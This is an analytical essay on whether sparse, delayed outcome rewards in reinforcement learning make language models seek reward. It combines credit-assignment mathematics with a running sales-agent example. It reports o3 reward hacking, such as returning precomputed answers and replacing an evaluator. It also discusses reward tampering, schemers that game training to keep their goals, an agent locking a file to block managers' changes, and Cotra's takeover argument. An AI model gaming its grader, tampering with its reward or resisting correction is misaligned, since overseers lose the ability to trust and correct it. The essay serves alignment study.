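# Do sparse, delayed outcome rewards teach AI systems to want reward itself?

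## What would it mean for a model to want reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use this method to teach language models long tasks, such as repairing software. On many of these tasks, the only reward comes at the end, when the attempt has succeeded or failed. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from this. It may learn to do the task, it may learn habits that happened to earn reward, or it may learn to pursue the reward and treat the task as a way to get it.

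A model wants something, in the loose sense used here, if its behaviour is directed towards that thing. If an action stops leading to the thing and the model finds out, it stops taking the action. This use of "want" makes no claim about feelings.

### From text to outcomes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of AI capabilities and risks, describes two main stages of training a language model. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the model learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world. In post-training, developers refine it. They may give it worked examples to copy or use reinforcement learning, where the reward comes either from human preferences or, in areas such as mathematics and code, from an automatic check. The model becomes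 an agent when developers give it tools, a memory and software that lets it act in many steps.

The model being trained is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action given the situation so far. One attempt at a task is called an episode. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents from final results alone, describes a loop in which the policy proposes an action and the environment carries it out and returns feedback. This repeats until the policy stops or runs out of turns or memory, and then a grader judges the result. In that paper, the grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one thing about the agent's code. The agent does not see the tests beforehand.

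Suppose there are $M$ tests. A dense reward gives partial credit, the fraction of tests passed. A sparse reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all } M \text{ tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

A grader can be a test, a person, a second model that has learned to imitate people's judgments, or an entry in a company's books. OpenAI's developer documentation, for a feature the company is now retiring, describes graders that compare a model's answer with a reference answer and return a grade between 0 and 1. If the grader scores only the final result, the reward is an outcome reward. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when such rewards are sparse and late, they show whether the whole attempt worked but not which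 decisions made it work. Good decisions, mistakes and irrelevant habits in the same attempt all receive the same signal.

### A sales agent and a database

Suppose an agent handles software subscription renewals. It writes to a customer whose contract is running out, answers questions, proposes terms and follows up. Nobody scores its messages. Ninety days after the first message, a script looks up the customer's row in a database. The whole attempt earns a reward of 1 if the row reads "renewed" and 0 otherwise.

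After the customer decides, the billing software registers a payment, the database stores a status, the script reads the status, and the training algorithm uses the result to change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, calls this kind of chain the reward process. A model that does well by one part of the chain normally does well by the rest, and Carlsmith mostly treats them as one thing. This is convenient, but it hides an ambiguity in the phrase "wanting reward". A model might care about the database row, the script's result or the change to its own weights, and in ordinary training nobody could tell which.

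Carlsmith also defines the length of an episode as the stretch of time beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without being penalised in training. By that definition, the sales agent's episode lasts 90 days, even if it sends its last message on day two. If the agent bullies a customer into saying yes, its score drops if the customer backs out in week six, but not if they back out on day 91.

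Three different models could come out of this training. The first aims to serve customers, and recommends renewal because the product suits them. The second aims for renewals, and looks after customers because satisfied customers renew. The third aims at what the database will record. It has worked out that a script reads a row in the database, and it chooses its actions by what it expects that row to contain. As long as every customer in training really is better off renewing and the database is accurate, all three models send the same messages and earn the same rewards, so the rewards give no reason to prefer one model over another.

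The first model would advise a customer who has outgrown the product to leave, while the other two would keep selling. A database bug could reveal the difference between the second and third models. Suppose the bug marks any account with a free one-month extension as renewed. The second model would not exploit it, because a free month is not a sale, but the third would start giving out free months.

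The third model may not have abandoned the goal it was given. Carlsmith distinguishes AI systems that value reward from "training saints", which directly pursue the goal that the reward process specifies. That goal is roughly whatever earns reward across a wide range of hypothetical situations with the process held fixed. If training rewards getting gold coins in all those situations, the goal is gold coins. For the sales agent, with the bug held fixed as part of the process, a row that reads "renewed" earns reward in every situation. On a strict reading, then, the training saint is the model that gives away free months, though Carlsmith grants that the specified goal is not always clear. The third model is distinct because it cares about the row as the thing that counts toward reward, so it will switch if told that the script now reads a different row.

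### Two definitions

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Turner uses the example of going out for pizza. When you take a bite, the taste triggers reward in your brain, and credit assignment (the process of working out which earlier thoughts and actions contributed to the reward) strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby." A reward optimizer would rather have the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. Turner thinks training will seldom produce reward optimizers as its main result.

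Whether the pizza example shows people to be reward optimizers depends largely on what counts as the reward. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would take the pleasure without the pizza unless they were really hungry. That would make most people reward optimizers if pleasure were the brain's reward signal, but Turner doubts that it is.

Turner's definition doesn't refer to an agent's internals, and Turner states explicitly that an agent can meet it without representing reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, instead define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and observing how the model's behaviour changes. "Grader" here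 includes the source of reward in training, an evaluator in a test and a monitor watching a released product. Reward-seeking in this sense can also vary with the setting. For example, a model might rely on habits of pleasing people in ordinary chat and reason about graders only on coding tasks that resemble its training.

Sometimes the two definitions agree. The shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), shows a version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from late in a training run, whose user asks for a random odd number. A stray block of data beside the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. It has put the apparent reward ahead of the task, and it has done so because of a belief about the grader. (This is one hand-picked transcript, so it illustrates the idea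 without showing how common the behaviour is.)

In an older case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to go in circles, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. It would choose points over finishing, so it seems to fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But Højmark and colleagues explicitly exclude it because it has no awareness of its situation.

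The sales agent could be a similar case. Suppose the database bug was present throughout training, and the model learned to grant a free month around day 80 without any notion of why this helps. It reliably earns reward without a renewal, and it never considers a grader. If engineers then fix the bug and tell the model, a reward-seeker in the sense of Højmark and colleagues would stop granting free months at once, but this model would continue until further training removed the habit. Whether it was ever a reward optimizer depends on whether Turner's word "reliably" covers only situations like those in training or also ones where the habit no longer earns reward.

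A model can also be somewhat reward-seeking without being a reward optimizer. An example is a model that formats its reports to suit what it thinks the grader likes but would never sacrifice a customer's interests for a higher score.

Højmark and colleagues' definition seems to me too useful to give up when we ask what training instils, because it identifies the feature a model would carry over to a new job with a new grader.

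Under this definition, nobody can tell whether a model wants reward from its behaviour in a single setting. The boundary is also soft, as its authors admit, since awareness of being graded comes in degrees. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post that models how reward-seeking might spread during training, uses a similar notion of a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across many tasks and acts on that reasoning. It places at the opposite extreme a model that has merely memorised a table of good actions for every training task, which could also earn full marks.

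### Hacking and tampering

Much of what people cite as evidence of reward-seeking directly shows reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, describes cases from o3. Asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step needed to time the code accurately. When METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

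METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. A footnote in the post says that the model receives no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations, so cheating earned o3 no reward. METR's interpretation is that o3 learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over. That fits a model that seeks the approval of anything that looks like a grader and a model that has learned a set of cheating habits equally well.

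Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define it as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, excluding the gaming of a reward function that stays intact. They distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that function receives. A sales agent would be doing the first if it edited the grading script, and the second if it typed "renewed" into the row. The same act can be both hacking and tampering, as when o3, given a programming-contest problem, replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success.

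Each of the three can also occur alone. The CoastRunners boat hacks without altering the scoring or being aware of it. Højmark and colleagues give a coding example in which a model has a fixed habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, though this is already close to tampering if those tests determine the reward.

A sales agent could seek reward without doing anything wrong. It might study how the company grades it, conclude that the database is accurate and hard to manipulate, and earn its renewals through excellent service. It would still change its behavior if it learned that the company had started to grade something else.

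An agent might tamper with its grader for some reason other than a better score. Turner quotes a remark by Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher, that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward, if only to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking, but it also fits the definition of tampering used by Everitt and colleagues, which includes blocking updates to the reward function. Suppose the customer-serving agent learns that managers plan to rewrite the script to reward selling unnecessary add-ons, and it locks the file to stop them. It has then tampered without seeking or gaining any reward.

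### For its own sake, or for something else

A model that seeks reward may value it terminally, as an end, or instrumentally, as a means. Carlsmith compares an engineer who loves good performance reviews for their own sake with one who wants them in order to get a raise and buy a nicer house, though both study what the reviewer likes.

The instrumental motive could be harmless. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants its designers to get raises and expects a high score to help. People worry about the version that involves power. A model with a long-term aim of its own may expect training to change that aim if it scores poorly, so it scores well to preserve the aim until it has more freedom to act. Carlsmith calls a model that games training in pursuit of power a schemer.

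Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave the distinction between instrumental and terminal reward-seeking out of their definition, because both kinds of model adjust to the grader while one is present. The two differ once the grader no longer has influence over the model. An instrumental seeker then has no reason to please it, while a terminal seeker still cares about approval, though it is unclear what approval would consist of with no grader present. So a measurement of reward-seeking, however good, does not settle whether a model wants reward itself. Turner is sceptical that agents will become terminal seekers, which would value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things.

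### Planning, and acting on the grader

Foresight and treating grading as open to influence need not occur together, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* argued. An agent has foresight if it chooses actions by working out where they lead. Separately, its behaviour may treat the grading as a part of the world it can influence, or as fixed from outside. People often picture a reward-seeker as having both properties, as a far-sighted planner that intends to manipulate its own scoring machinery.

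The commenter's example is a health coach whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. With foresight, and with the grading open to influence, it plots to seize its own reward signal and set it to infinity. With foresight and the grading fixed, it forces the user into endless exercise, because that is what the formula pays for. Neither outcome strictly needs a plan. An agent without foresight might interfere with its reward signal slightly, by accident, and get reinforced for it, then do so more and more until the behaviour is dependable. Threats against the user could grow from accidents in the same way. The sales agent has its own four versions:

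| | Grading fixed | Grading open to influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Works out which contract terms will trap customers past day 90 | Looks for a way to write "renewed" into the database unnoticed |
| **Does not plan** | Once sent a guilt-inducing message that paid, and now sends it to everyone | Once set off an error that marked an account as renewed, and now sets it off every time |

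Foresight is independent of the other property because it concerns how an agent arrives at its actions, while the other concerns what those actions affect. A chess player can calculate twenty moves ahead and never think of bribing the arbiter. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues allow that tampering might not require advanced causal reasoning, since agents often learn to do something before they understand it.

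Neither property is the same as reward-seeking. The agent that triggers the database error by habit tampers with its grading but has no beliefs about a grader. The agent that traps customers might be a reward-seeker, if it chose day 90 because the script runs then, or it might only want renewals and have noticed that trapped customers stay. The agents also need different safeguards. Locking the database would stop both agents in the right-hand column but wouldn't help the customers of the two agents in the left-hand column.

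## What does a single late reward actually reinforce?

The algorithm that trains the sales agent receives one number, 90 days after the first message, with no information about why the customer renewed. The usual method for turning that number into changes to the model's weights is the policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they came before an above-average reward.

### One number for every action

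Suppose an episode $\tau$ runs through situations $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, and a grader then pays a reward $R(\tau)$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, gives each possible action a probability. Training tries to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, so

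$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a whole episode is a long product. At every step it contains the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the customer responds as they did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the customer's terms drop out of the gradient because the model's weights have no influence on them. Only the model's own choices remain:

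$$\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Training algorithms also subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, usually the average reward. This leaves the average gradient alone, because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to one and a constant reward therefore pushes them all nowhere. It does reduce the noise. The update from one episode is then

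$$g = \big(R(\tau) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for language models, where each action is a token (a word or piece of a word).

Each term in the sum is a change to the weights that would make one action more likely. The factor in front does not depend on $t$, so it is the same for every action. If half of all customers renew, then $b = 0.5$, and a renewal multiplies every term by $+0.5$ while a lost customer multiplies every term by $-0.5$. The concession that won the customer over gets the same factor as the greeting and the typo in the third message. Some versions of the algorithm credit an action only with rewards that come after it, and OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an online course, proves that this is valid. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, because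 that reward comes after every action.

Equal credit still produces unequal changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, relate the size of the push to how undecided the model is. Measured on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, the average squared size of one term is

$$1 - \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^2.$$

This is 0.5 for an even choice between two actions and about 0.02 for a 99-to-1 choice. So a late reward mostly changes decisions where the model's probabilities are still close to even, and it changes settled habits slowly, whether they are good or bad.

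Given enough episodes, training can also distinguish useful actions from useless ones. A concession that wins customers appears more often in successes than in failures, so training reinforces it overall. A cheerful greeting that makes no difference appears about equally often in both, so the pushes toward and away from it cancel out. The update is correct on average, but this cancelling takes many episodes.

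### Groups and critics

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of choosing the baseline. The algorithm runs the same task $G$ times and compares each attempt with the group. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the credit for attempt $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j).$$

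The version in *Harnessing Uncertainty* also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale. Without that division, if one attempt out of eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so every token in the successful attempt gets $+0.875$ and every token in the others gets $-0.125$. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

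GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point. That is easy when the task runs in a software container that engineers can reset, but impossible when a sales agent negotiates with a customer, who will remember the earlier attempts.

The main alternative is a learned critic, a second network that looks at an unfinished attempt and predicts its final reward. Write the prediction as $V(s_t)$. In the simplest setting, the credit for action $t$ is

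$$\hat{A}_t = R(\tau) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose a negotiation is going well and the critic predicts 0.6. At step 20 the agent insults the customer, the prediction falls to 0.05, and the customer eventually leaves. The later actions get $-0.05$, so they receive little of the blame. The insult gets about $-0.6$, but so do the good actions just before it. Another setting credits each action with the change in the prediction, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which assigns the blame to the insult alone but depends entirely on the critic being right. Algorithms often use a compromise between the two.

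A critic that predicts poorly can be worse than no critic. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal for up to 300 turns. They put a single score on the last token and used a critic to distribute credit across the earlier ones. The critic's explained variance is 1 when its predictions are perfect and negative when subtracting them adds noise. In a run with an untrained critic, it started at $-33.6$ and was negative at 30 of 58 logged steps. With a critic trained beforehand, it settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

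The first of these runs used a pass-or-fail reward and never improved on the model it started from. The second used a reward based on how many checks the agent passed, and raised the share of tasks solved on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. The two runs also used different training tasks, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the critic.

A critic, however accurate, predicts the recorded reward. If the sales database counts a free month as a renewal, a good critic's prediction will jump when the agent grants one. Finer credit assignment would then identify both the exploit and the honest work more precisely.

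### How success becomes rare

Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the attempt. It completes a 10-step task with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and a 50-step task with probability $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%, or one success in 194 attempts. If GRPO samples attempts in groups of eight, about 3% of groups contain no success on the 10-step task, compared with 96% on the 50-step task.

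This arithmetic is too pessimistic in that real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but it can also be too optimistic. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) chained school mathematics problems together so that each answer fed into the next question. A small language model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of two-problem chains, compared with the 68.5% that independent errors would predict. Chains seem to require an additional skill, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

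Motwani and colleagues also prove a result about how much training data long tasks need. In their model, a task has $H$ steps. Step $j$ succeeds with probability $q_j$ if everything before it succeeded, and the reward is 1 only if all steps succeed. The chance of a full success is

$$s_H = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_H.$$

They assume that each $q_j$ starts out bounded away from 0 and 1, and that the skill needed at each depth uses some weights of its own and some that all depths share. They use the update derived above, with the average reward as baseline. The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio for a batch of $N$ episodes is then proportional to $N s_H$. Since $s_H$ shrinks exponentially with $H$, the batch has to grow exponentially to compensate. Even without noise, the improvement available from an update shrinks exponentially with $H$.

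Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, derive the same rate in a different way. They divide a problem into $n$ intermediate results and assume that the model reaches each one independently with probability $p$, once it has the earlier results it needs. They also assume that the parts of the gradient for different results are independent. The signal-to-noise ratio for a single outcome reward is then proportional to $p^{n/2}$. (They divide the mean by the standard deviation, whereas Motwani and colleagues divide the squared mean by the variance, so squaring this ratio gives the same rate, $p^n$.) If $p$ is 90%, going from 10 intermediate results to 50 multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 68.

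The growth comes from starting with tasks that the model almost never completes. A curriculum avoids this by starting with short tasks and adding a step once the model has mastered the previous ones. To complete a 50-step task half the time, the model must get each step right about 98.6% of the time. Motwani and colleagues show that if the model reaches that level before each extension and forgets nothing, the batch only has to grow in proportion to $H$. Rewarding every correct step gives the same linear growth.

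Their experiments partly support this theory. Training only on chains of five problems reduced the model's success on such chains from 3.6% to 1.5%, while a curriculum raised it to 9.8%. According to the theory, training on a random mixture of lengths should have worked like the curriculum, but slower by a factor of roughly $H$. Instead, it left the model unable to solve any five-problem chains.

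Fu and colleagues tested intermediate rewards on generated mathematics problems, using another AI model to judge how far each part of an attempt had advanced along a reference solution. The choice of reward made little difference on the easiest problems and a good deal on the harder ones:

| Intermediate results needed | Before training | Outcome reward | Reward for each segment's progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
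| 8 | 13% | 68% | 65% |
| 16 | 6% | 8% | 42% |
| 24 | 6% | 9% | 19% |

The training signal depends on where credit goes as well as how much there is. In the theory of Fu and colleagues, scoring a whole attempt by the fraction of the problem it solved removes the exponential decay in the signal-to-noise ratio. Under some conditions on how the intermediate results depend on one another, the ratio then falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each turn gets credit for its own progress, the ratio stays roughly constant for a strict chain of steps and improves with length when the parts are independent.

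Developers also use curricula to train agents. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose training starts with a low limit on tool calls and expands to 75 turns. Starting with a long horizon sometimes helps, though. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a long fixed horizon helped GRPO on a benchmark of complicated tasks across several apps but made training unstable on another benchmark. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that allowing agents up to 20 steps slowed early learning but eventually improved results on websites that required exploration. That study trained agents to imitate their own successful attempts, which is cruder than the policy gradient but also credits each success as a whole.

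When success is rare, the training update is close to copying the few attempts that worked, including any steps that didn't contribute to the success. With a success rate of 0.5%, each success carries a weight of $+0.995$ and each failure only $-0.005$.

### What stands out from the noise

Now suppose success is common, and the difficulty is working out what caused it. Half of all customers renew. The agent sometimes mentions a competitor's price, and this raises the chance of renewal by five percentage points. To see the effect, compare $n$ episodes in which the agent mentions the price with $n$ in which it does not. The standard error of the difference between the two renewal rates, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

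$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

For an effect of size $d$ to equal two standard errors, each arm of the comparison needs $n = 2/d^2$ episodes. An effect of 5 percentage points ($d = 0.05$) needs 800 episodes per arm, and an effect of 30 points needs about 20.

A single remark is rarely worth 30 points, but a disposition, a general tendency that shows up in many decisions, can add that much by helping repeatedly. Suppose the agent works carefully throughout some episodes, and care helps on six occasions by five points each. Those episodes then score 30 points higher than the careless ones. This effect is six times as large as that of the single remark, so detecting it takes one thirty-sixth as many episodes.

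This works best if the agent is careful for the whole episode or not at all. If it decides separately on each of the six occasions, most episodes mix care and carelessness, so they differ less from one another. The update can still add up the evidence from all six occasions if the same weights control the tendency to be careful each time. The number of episodes needed then falls by a factor of six instead of thirty-six, to about 130 per arm.

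Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn. This is a reasonable concern for actions the model has to learn separately, but it applies much less to a tendency the model can express on every turn, because more turns give the tendency more chances to affect the outcome.

Being useful across many tasks helps a habit in the same way. Suppose the sales agent trains equally on 40 kinds of work, including renewals. Detecting the effect of the remark about the competitor takes 1,600 renewal episodes, counting both arms, which means 64,000 episodes overall. Every episode provides evidence about a habit that helps with all 40 kinds of work.

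So noisy late rewards favour persistent, general dispositions over small tactical choices. Two standard errors is a convention for human readers, but a training algorithm updates on weaker evidence too, and given enough episodes it will also learn the five-point remark. Until then, chance can make the remark more or less likely, while the broad disposition strengthens fairly steadily.

One important exception is a single action with a very large effect, which is as easy to learn as a disposition. If granting a free month makes the database record a renewal every time, renewals jump from 50% to 100%, and fewer than ten episodes per arm would be enough to detect the effect. The agent could learn this exploit as a narrow habit, without any general interest in databases or graders.

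Experiments by Motwani and colleagues offer some evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model things that carry over to other tasks. After training on chained school mathematics problems, their model's score on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. Training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Performance on long documents also improved slightly, while geometry got slightly worse. The most likely explanation is that the model improved at the skill of holding on to intermediate results. The experiments did not test whether a motive would carry over in the same way.

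### Checking the work and thinking about the grader

Reward-seeking may seem to follow from this, because thinking about the grader is a persistent, general disposition. An agent can do it at every step of every task, and on many tasks it will help. Before each message, the sales agent could consider what the script will find in the database on day 90, and a coding agent could consider what the hidden tests are likely to cover.

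But "check your work" has the same advantages. The sales agent could compare each draft with the contract before sending it, and the coding agent could run its program on awkward inputs. If checking and thinking about the grader each add 30 points, each needs about 20 episodes per arm. The update uses the reward and the probabilities of the actions, with no term for the motive behind an action. Other broad habits, such as making a plan or rereading the instructions, have the same advantages.

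The mathematics of credit assignment therefore gives a reason to expect late rewards to shape general ways of working, including reward-seeking. This is a weaker claim than people sometimes draw from the mathematics. These ways of working compete, and which one spreads fastest depends on how much each adds to the reward and how often the model already uses it.

The two dispositions can also occur together. A model might reason that the tests will probably include an empty file, and so check what its program does with one. If the check and the thought about the tests always occur in the same episodes, the update strengthens both, and no amount of reward data can show which one led to the success. Telling their effects apart would require episodes that contain one without the other.

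### Sparse, long and late

People often describe tasks like the sales agent's as "long-horizon" and leave it there. This runs together several properties that affect training differently. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) complains that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. A delayed reward may depend heavily on what the agent did, only later. In the survey's sense, a reward is sparse when the agent's actions hardly ever make a difference to it, either because success is rare or because chance decides most outcomes. (The word can also simply mean that most steps receive no reward, which is true of every outcome reward on a task of more than a few steps.)

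Here are three invented tasks, each of which is difficult in one way only:

| Task | Actions | Chance of success | Wait for the result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email a stranger who almost never replies | 1 | 0.1% | An hour |
| Repair a program, with 99% reliability at each step | 50 | 60% | A few minutes |
| Email a loyal customer about a renewal | 1 | 60% | 90 days |

The first has a sparse reward, the second a long horizon, and the third a delay. The exponential results above apply to long horizons that make success rare, not to delay itself.

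Delay alone does not change the update. The formula for $g$ includes the actions, their probabilities and the reward, but not the time elapsed. If the same actions lead to the same reward, the algorithm computes the same update whether the reward arrives after 90 seconds or 90 days.

Some algorithms give earlier actions less credit by discounting the reward for each step between the action and the reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the first action in a 50-step episode keeps about 61% of the credit. But these discounts normally count steps, so a 90-day wait in which the agent does nothing doesn't reduce the credit. *T1* and *Harnessing Uncertainty* both use no discount. The survey also warns about methods that assume more recent actions are more responsible for the outcome. If the agent's first email decided the matter and a dozen reminders followed, these methods would reinforce the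 reminders.

The effects of delay on training are practical. One problem is stale data. If results take 90 days to arrive, a model that its developers update every day will have changed 90 times before the first one comes in, and the formula is only correct for episodes that the current model produced. Algorithms can correct for this by weighting old episodes according to how likely the new model would be to produce them, but the weights quickly become extreme. If the new model is 5% more likely to take each of 50 actions, it is about 11 times more likely to produce the whole episode. *T1* limits the correction for each token, so that the update stops pushing the token's probability once it has moved by 20%, and keeps its data within one update of the current model. A company with a 90-day wait would have to accept much older data or leave the model unchanged for three months at a time.

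A longer delay also gives outside events more time to affect the outcome. The customer may go bankrupt, or a competitor may halve its prices. If such events are unrelated to what the agent did, they add noise without biasing the update, but the noise can greatly increase the number of episodes needed. If outside events decide half of all renewals, effectively by coin toss, the remark's effect falls from five points to 2.5, and the episodes needed per arm rise from 800 to 3,200. The survey describes a remedy, the counterfactual advantage, which adjusts the baseline for events that the agent's action did not influence. For the sales agent, an accurate record of which customers went bankrupt would help with this adjustment.

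If a company trains on old sales records, outside causes can not only add noise but also hide whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang gives a small proof of this, which can be adapted to sales. Suppose every customer on record renewed, and the human sales staff gave discounts to half of them for reasons they never wrote down. The discounts may have kept customers who were about to leave. Or they may have made no difference, and a discount would have offended the customers who didn't get one. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, so the records don't show whether discounts help or hurt.

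Real-world results are also scarce. *T1* trained on 512 episodes per update, so it went through 1,600 episodes in just over three updates. A company with 100 renewals a month would need 16 months to collect that many, but only about two weeks to collect the 40 or so that reveal a 30-point disposition, plus the 90-day wait in either case. Its agent could therefore pick up a habit of checking carefully, or of asking what the script will read, more than a year before the data showed whether to mention a competitor's price.

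## Why might long outcomes favour a policy that models its own grading?

A late reward strengthens general habits that tend to come before success, and thinking about the grader is only one of them. Some researchers argue that training favours this habit over the others. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex's rewards come from human judgments and other measures of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Alex eventually understands how people grade it. It then makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to them, and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever that earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

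Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training keeps working as they scale it up, and they take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra finds the scaling assumption plausible, and adopts the other two only to see what would happen without further precautions.

The part of the argument that concerns reward can stand without the part about takeover. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* adds an account of models that seek reward within an episode. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, add an account of which motives training favours. Put together, the case has six premises:

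1. An outcome reward fixes the result and leaves the means open.
2. The recorded result sometimes departs from the intended one.
3. A policy that models the reward process therefore earns more than one that does not, and long tasks offer more chances to do so.
4. Models can already think about their grading, and sometimes act on those thoughts.
5. Training strengthens these thoughts and spreads them across tasks.
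6. The result is a model that wants reward for its own sake.

None of these authors sets the argument out in this form, and none of them asserts the sixth premise without reservation.

### 1. The means stay open

Once Magma puts Alex to work, Alex's rewards could depend on the efficiency of the computer chips it designs or on how much money it makes for Magma per day. Alex could make that money in many ways, just as a row marked "renewed" could result from good advice, relentless pestering or a misleading email.

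Developers can object that they don't have to reward the outcome alone. In Cotra's story, Magma penalises illegal and immoral business plans, and it may give Alex much less reward for winning a game by cheating than for losing honestly. Pretraining also narrows the model's choices. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the behaviour of current models still depends a lot on pretraining, even after reinforcement learning. A model that learned to write from human correspondence may never consider most of the ways to extract a signature.

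But penalties only cover what evaluators notice, and long attempts are hard to review. The software-repair attempts that Zhang cites were each about as long as a novel. Cotra expects the problem to get worse once many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, because the researchers will then have to rely on crude measures, such as whether profits are going up.

So the premise holds for long tasks, but it is weak, because an agent that is free to choose its methods can succeed through excellent work as well as through trickery.

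### 2. The record departs from the result

People make systematic errors when they judge work. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than for reporting it. In a less dramatic example, a model that runs Magma's supply chain could improve daily efficiency, which people notice, and neglect protection against rare but very costly shortages.

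An agent can benefit from knowing about grading errors only if they are systematic, because it has to predict an error and act on it. If the sales database loses 2% of renewals at random, knowing this doesn't help any agent.

A business result also looks harder to fake than a good impression, because charm may sway a human rater but does not produce a payment. Companies audit their accounts for reasons unrelated to AI, and engineers fix the bugs they find.

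Cotra argues that each repair changes what Alex gains from modelling its grading but doesn't remove the gain. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex gains from learning what they overlook. If Magma sets up scenes that tempt Alex to misbehave, Alex gains from recognising when it is in one. This argument assumes that some exploitable flaw always remains. Cotra thinks that removing every flaw would take unusually clever training, extraordinary caution or both, but she doesn't say it is impossible.

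An accurate record can also fail to capture what the company wanted. Suppose a customer renews because the agent buried the cancellation deadline at the bottom of a long email. The payment is real and the record is correct, but the customer is worse off. Any agent that wants renewals gains from this trick, whether or not it models the record. Modelling the record gives an agent an advantage only when the record differs from the renewal, as it does when a bug counts a free month as a renewal. Cotra's supply-chain example is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that simply valued daily efficiency would make the same bad trade without considering its evaluators.

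### 3. Modelling the grader pays

Cotra supports this premise by comparing a model that plays the training game with one that is straightforwardly honest. The first does honest work when that earns the most reward and deceives when deceit earns more. The honest model can therefore at best match the first, and only if training never presents a situation in which a model could realise that deceit would earn more. If there are even a few such situations, the best strategy overall is to play the training game and watch for them.

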